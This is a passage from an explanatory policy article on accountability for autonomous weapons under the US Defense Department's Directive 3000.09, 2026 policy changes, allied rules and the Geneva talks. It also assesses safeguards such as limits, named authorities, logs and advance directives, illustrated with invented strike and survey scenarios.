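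The directive's design requirement obliges engineers to make human judgment possible. A separate clause obliges the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Neither clause requires a person to approve each attack, although Pentagon officials sometimes imply that one does. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That cannot be right if "in the loop" means approving each strike, because the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

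Weapons must complete their attacks within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. In the tanker strike, this rule would have kept the aircraft from searching for targets beyond its 30 kilometres of road, but it would not have saved the villagers, who were queuing within the permitted area and hours.

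Testers must examine the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. A weapon that rewrites its own targeting criteria in flight would have great difficulty meeting this requirement, because nobody could run the checks between updates. The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

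Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary check the test results, the training and the completed legal review. They must also confirm that somebody will monitor the weapon in service. The weapon needs both approvals again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if the military wants to use it on different targets or in a different environment.

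Whether a weapon needs this senior review depends on its intended use, as these invented cases show.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that attacks only the tanks an operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a missile attack | No, because it defends people locally and fires at objects |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No, under a similar exemption for deployed uncrewed vehicles |
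| The colonel's aircraft, sent to find any fuel truck on a road | Yes |
| An unarmed undersea vehicle on a three-week survey | No, because the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles |

### What the directive leaves open

The directive sets conditions and a procedure but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to an official quoted by Breaking Defense when it was released in 2023. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing and legal-review requirements, which on paper still apply. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals or waivers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it grants either.

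The directive also sets no acceptable error rate. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The colonel might therefore have launched an approved aircraft without any rule on how often it could mistake a water tanker for a fuel tanker.

A commander's approval can also go out of date during the flight. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, which makes the swarm semi-autonomous under the directive. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it does, and an attack violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who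 approved the original attack is liable under command responsibility.

In such a case, the search area grows with the square of the delay. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, after five minutes they may be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they started, an area of π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres. A commander who considered the civilians around one formation will soon have considered only a small part of the ground the swarm may search.

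Errors can also occur before anyone launches a weapon. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, which their reportedly outdated data listed as a military facility. A review of the weapon that hit the school would not have found that error. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring it under the directive, but it might also bring in a lot of ordinary intelligence software, which reviewers have limited time to examine.

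The directive assigns duties to offices and to broad groups, such as the people who direct the use of a weapon. It does not explicitly require anyone to record who gave a weapon its goal in a particular operation.

### Three changes in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that called for an "AI-first" force and provided for a body that could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the memo's effect on it is open to dispute. On a broad reading, officials could use the new power to waive the directive's tests or its senior review. On a narrow reading, the memo speeds up purchasing and paperwork, and anyone who wants to skip the senior review must still ask the deputy secretary. The Pentagon's statement to NOTUS in June cited the directive as current policy, which fits the narrow reading better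 but does not rule out waivers in individual cases.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how commanders choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter predicts a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

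Holding a commander answerable for the timing of attacks that software starts keeps accountability with the commander, where it has traditionally been, but makes it harder to exercise. The commander needs to know when the software will start an attack and have time to object. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

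On 5 June, President Trump signed the third document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, then review it every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

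That description fits the memorandum as a whole, which repeatedly refers to the chain of command, but its one specific sentence on accountability is narrower. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The sentence does not mention attacks. A commander still answers for an unlawful strike under the law of war and military rules that predate the memorandum. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

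It defines "controllability", which bears directly on delegated goals, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An aircraft under jamming, or an undersea vehicle between reports, is hard to call controllable unless "as needed" allows correction hours or days later.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on. The AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A supplier that cannot stop a later misuse has less to answer for, so more of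 the responsibility falls on officials and commanders, though the supplier would still have to answer for a defect that it had concealed.

### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. Two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force. No new version had come to public notice by 2 December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether a revision exists or what it contains. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or signed a new directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

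*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin work by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, they expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers to the headquarters. Anyone investigating an accident would then have to establish which powers the headquarters held that day and which had stayed with the army, navy or regional commander.

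Congress could make some of the rules more permanent by putting them in a statute, which a secretary cannot waive as easily as a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered a Senate committee's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July. According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive also uses without defining. The reporting requirement may do more for accountability, because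 people outside the Pentagon would learn of incidents that might need investigating.

### What America's allies require

America's allies agree that a human must be responsible, but differ on how precisely their rules identify that person.

| Rules | Who must be identifiable |
|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The offices that approve a weapon; in use, anyone who authorises, directs or operates it |
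| United Kingdom, JSP 936 (2024) | A senior officer for responsible AI in each major defence organisation |
| NATO, principles of responsible use (2021) | A human, though the principles name no post |
| Australia, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) | Whoever a project identifies when it asks who is responsible for the AI |

Britain's arrangement is the most concrete, because somebody outside the Ministry of Defence can ask which officer was supposed to ensure that a unit's AI met the ministry's ethical principles. But that officer oversees many systems and would probably know nothing about a particular mission, so an investigator would still have to find the commander who gave the weapon its goal. An earlier British policy paper, from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American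 wording.

NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility but leave the details to member states, which keep legal authority over their own forces. In a joint operation, this could leave nobody answerable for the whole mission unless the governments settle the question beforehand. If a British officer sets the goal, an American unit launches the aircraft and a third country supplies the target data, each government can point to a person who is responsible for only part of the mission.

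The Australian method is a tool for projects, not a binding policy. Its questions include who is responsible for the AI and how the military records what the AI does. In the Geneva talks, Australia has also described a wider "system of control", a series of checks that runs from a weapon's design through training and targeting to a review after the action. Spreading control over many stages gives more people a chance to catch a mistake, but it can also lead each of them to assume that someone at another stage will catch it, so someone needs to answer for how the checks fit together.

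### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 it added that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation, when necessary to comply with the law. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text.

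In September 2026 the group produced a text on human judgment and control. In November a review conference of the treaty's members gave negotiators two years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Just Security, the United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The new mandate delays any result until about 2028.

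Whether a commitment is legally binding matters to accountability. Other states can hold a government to a treaty, while a government that ignores a political declaration may face only criticism. But governments may accept more detailed commitments when these aren't binding, and a detailed voluntary standard could still help a court decide what a careful commander would have done.

Supporters of a treaty generally want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC, for example, would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of the others, and supervision that allows a person to step in. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. The Congressional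 Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

The United States has argued that existing law already governs these weapons and has preferred voluntary measures to a new treaty. It also prefers the term "judgment" to "control". In the American view, a weapon should carry out the commander's intention, and one that steers itself may do that better than one a person controls by hand. For example, a pilot has less control over a guided missile's flight than over a gun, but is more likely to hit the intended target with the missile. The argument works less well when the intention is general. An aircraft that attacks something resembling a fuel truck may carry out the commander's instruction and still kill people the commander did not intend to attack.

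The difference between "judgment" and "control" may matter less to an investigator than whether the rules require evidence of either. A government can claim that its officers exercised judgment or control over any attack. Testing that claim requires records from before and during the mission.

### What each safeguard can prove

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. Pressing the button shows that someone had the authority to refuse and did not use it.

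| Safeguard | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area and targets | Whether the weapon stayed within its authority | Whether the limits were sensible |
| A named authority for each goal | Who accepted the goal and its limits | Whether that person understood the weapon |
| Logs | Which software ran, what the sensors detected and when | Often, why the software made its choice |
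| Renewed approval | That somebody reconsidered the mission at a known time | Whether they had good information |

#### Limits

Written limits help an investigator identify the right people to question. If the aircraft attacked outside its area, the likely causes are the software, the loading of the mission or interference with its navigation. If it attacked inside the area, the investigator needs to find out why the commander chose those limits. The investigator should also compare the aircraft's record of its position with the location of the damage, because false navigation signals from an enemy can make this record wrong.

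Limits also help prevent the harm if the commander bases them on what is known at launch. The colonel estimated the risk to civilians for an empty road at night. Ending the authority to attack at four in the morning would have matched that estimate and stopped the aircraft an hour before the strike. Limiting targets to "moving convoys of at least five vehicles" would have excluded the four parked tankers even if the software classified them as fuel trucks. However, these limits would also exclude real fuel trucks that travel alone, park or arrive after dawn.

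#### A named authority

The record of each delegated goal could name the one person who accepted it and state the goal's limits, when it was approved and when it expires. A named person should be answerable for as long as the goal is active. If the commander of a three-week undersea survey leaves the post on the tenth day, a successor has to accept the goal or recall the vehicle at its next report. Otherwise the reports will go to a commander who never approved the mission.

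Militaries can name responsible people when they want to. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on defences against drones. Every hurdle in the approval process must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov lists no such requirement for approvals. Delay can kill soldiers under drone attack, and the memo does not change the rules on using these defences. But an unsure official who has to justify only refusals has a reason to approve.

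Holding one named person answerable can also make them a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame for a system that others built. To reduce that risk, each person should sign only for what they can judge. The engineers can sign for the conditions in which they tested the software, and the commander for the place, the time and the reasons for the attack. The commander must also be free to refuse, because a signature is poor evidence of consent, let alone of judgment, if the officer would have lost the post by refusing.

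#### Logs

A useful log starts before take-off and records the goal, the limits, the target profile and the software version. Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the program, and store it with an office outside the unit. An investigator can then confirm that the copy being examined is the one used in flight. During the mission, the log should record the images used for each classification, the software's confidence score, the state of the radio link and every human command.

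Sending all this back can take too long. Suppose jamming leaves a link that carries 10,000 bits a second. A 500-kilobyte image takes 400 seconds to send, nearly seven minutes. A 2-kilobyte summary with the time, position, target type, confidence and software version takes 1.6 seconds. A munition about to destroy itself could often send the summary in time, but not the image, though any transmission may reveal the munition's position. Without a link, the record is lost unless it is stored in a part that survives the explosion.

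Even a complete log may not be enough to explain a mistake. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the same hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can substantially change its output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Engineers can rerun the saved software on the saved image and on slightly altered copies, such as one with a shadow removed, to see what changes the output. These tests are often enough to decide whether the system's original testers should have found the fault.

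Logs are also useless if nobody collects or reads them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the 2021 guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding had ended for the platform that managed the programme's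 data.

#### Renewed approval

Approval can expire after a set time or when conditions change. Either way, renewing it requires a working communications link. Suppose an eight-hour mission needs renewed approval every two hours. That means three renewals after launch, and suppose each has a 70 percent chance of getting through jamming. If the chances are independent, all three succeed in 0.7³ ≈ 34 percent of missions. Hourly approval requires seven renewals, and all seven succeed in only about 8 percent of missions. If the aircraft has to stop attacking when a renewal fails, an enemy with a jammer can defeat most missions.

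A weapon that requests approval only when something changes needs to send fewer messages. For example, a swarm's authority could end when a tank formation scatters and resume only when the commander renews it, which would make clear who authorised the new search. But the weapon must detect the change. If the same software both identifies targets and detects changes, it may miss the change for the same reason that it misidentified the target. A simple, separate test is safer. Even if the colonel's aircraft had mistaken water for fuel, it might still have counted a dozen people standing beside the tankers, which could have been enough to make it hold fire and request approval.

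Weapons such as the Phalanx act too fast for a person to keep renewing their authorization, so before switching the gun on, the crew has to decide when to switch it off.

### Can a commander approve decisions in advance?

In 2023, the Australian researcher Devitt proposed a way for commanders to approve a machine's actions before a mission. Her "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would rehearse possible situations at a human pace and record what the machine may do in each.

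For the undersea survey, an invented directive might read as follows:

- If fishing nets block the survey area, wait for up to 12 hours.
- If they are still there, survey the northern half of the strait instead.
- Never enter another country's waters.
- In any situation not covered here, stop surveying, surface when safe and ask.

The written directive separates the commander's decisions from the machine's, which a bare order to "survey the strait" would not do. If nets appear and the vehicle waits as directed, its commander cannot later claim that the vehicle decided alone. If it enters foreign waters, an investigator knows that it broke an explicit limit and can look for a fault in the software or navigation.

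The medical comparison supports part of the idea, because doctors and courts accept that a decision can carry authority long after the person who made it can no longer confirm it. But patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander may authorise harm to strangers who have not consented. A doctor can also recognise that a patient's directive didn't foresee the present situation, whereas software may apply a commander's directive anyway. And a medical directive exists to respect the patient's wishes, not to make the patient answer for the result, so the comparison supports acting on an advance decision better than it supports blaming someone for it.

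A more practical objection is that an officer may sign a directive in advance without understanding what could happen under it. The colonel could have approved attacks on "vehicles matching the fuel-truck profile" without knowing that water tankers matched it. The signature would then show who authorised the category, but not that the colonel understood what it included. A long directive could make this worse, because an officer with 60 pages to sign before midnight may not read them carefully.

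A rehearsal could give better evidence than a signature that the commander understands the machine. Before signing, the commander could predict whether the machine will attack or hold fire in 20 simulated situations, split evenly between the two. Somebody guessing at random would get at least 16 right only about 0.6 percent of the time. A commander who gets 18 right has shown some understanding of the machine and can study the two errors before launch. If a strike later goes wrong in one of those two ways, the record will show that the commander had been warned.

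But if the engineers hadn't thought to include water tankers, the colonel could have scored 20 out of 20 and still been surprised at five in the morning. The record would then help to clear the colonel, and the inquiry would move to whoever chose the 20 situations.

At six minutes each, they take two hours, which is a small part of a three-week survey but far too long when a target will be gone in ten minutes. Staff could prepare and rehearse a directive for each common type of mission, leaving the commander to add the place, the hours and any local dangers. This is quicker, but the staff then do most of the thinking, so they should sign for the standard part they wrote, and the commander should sign for the choice of directive and the local details.
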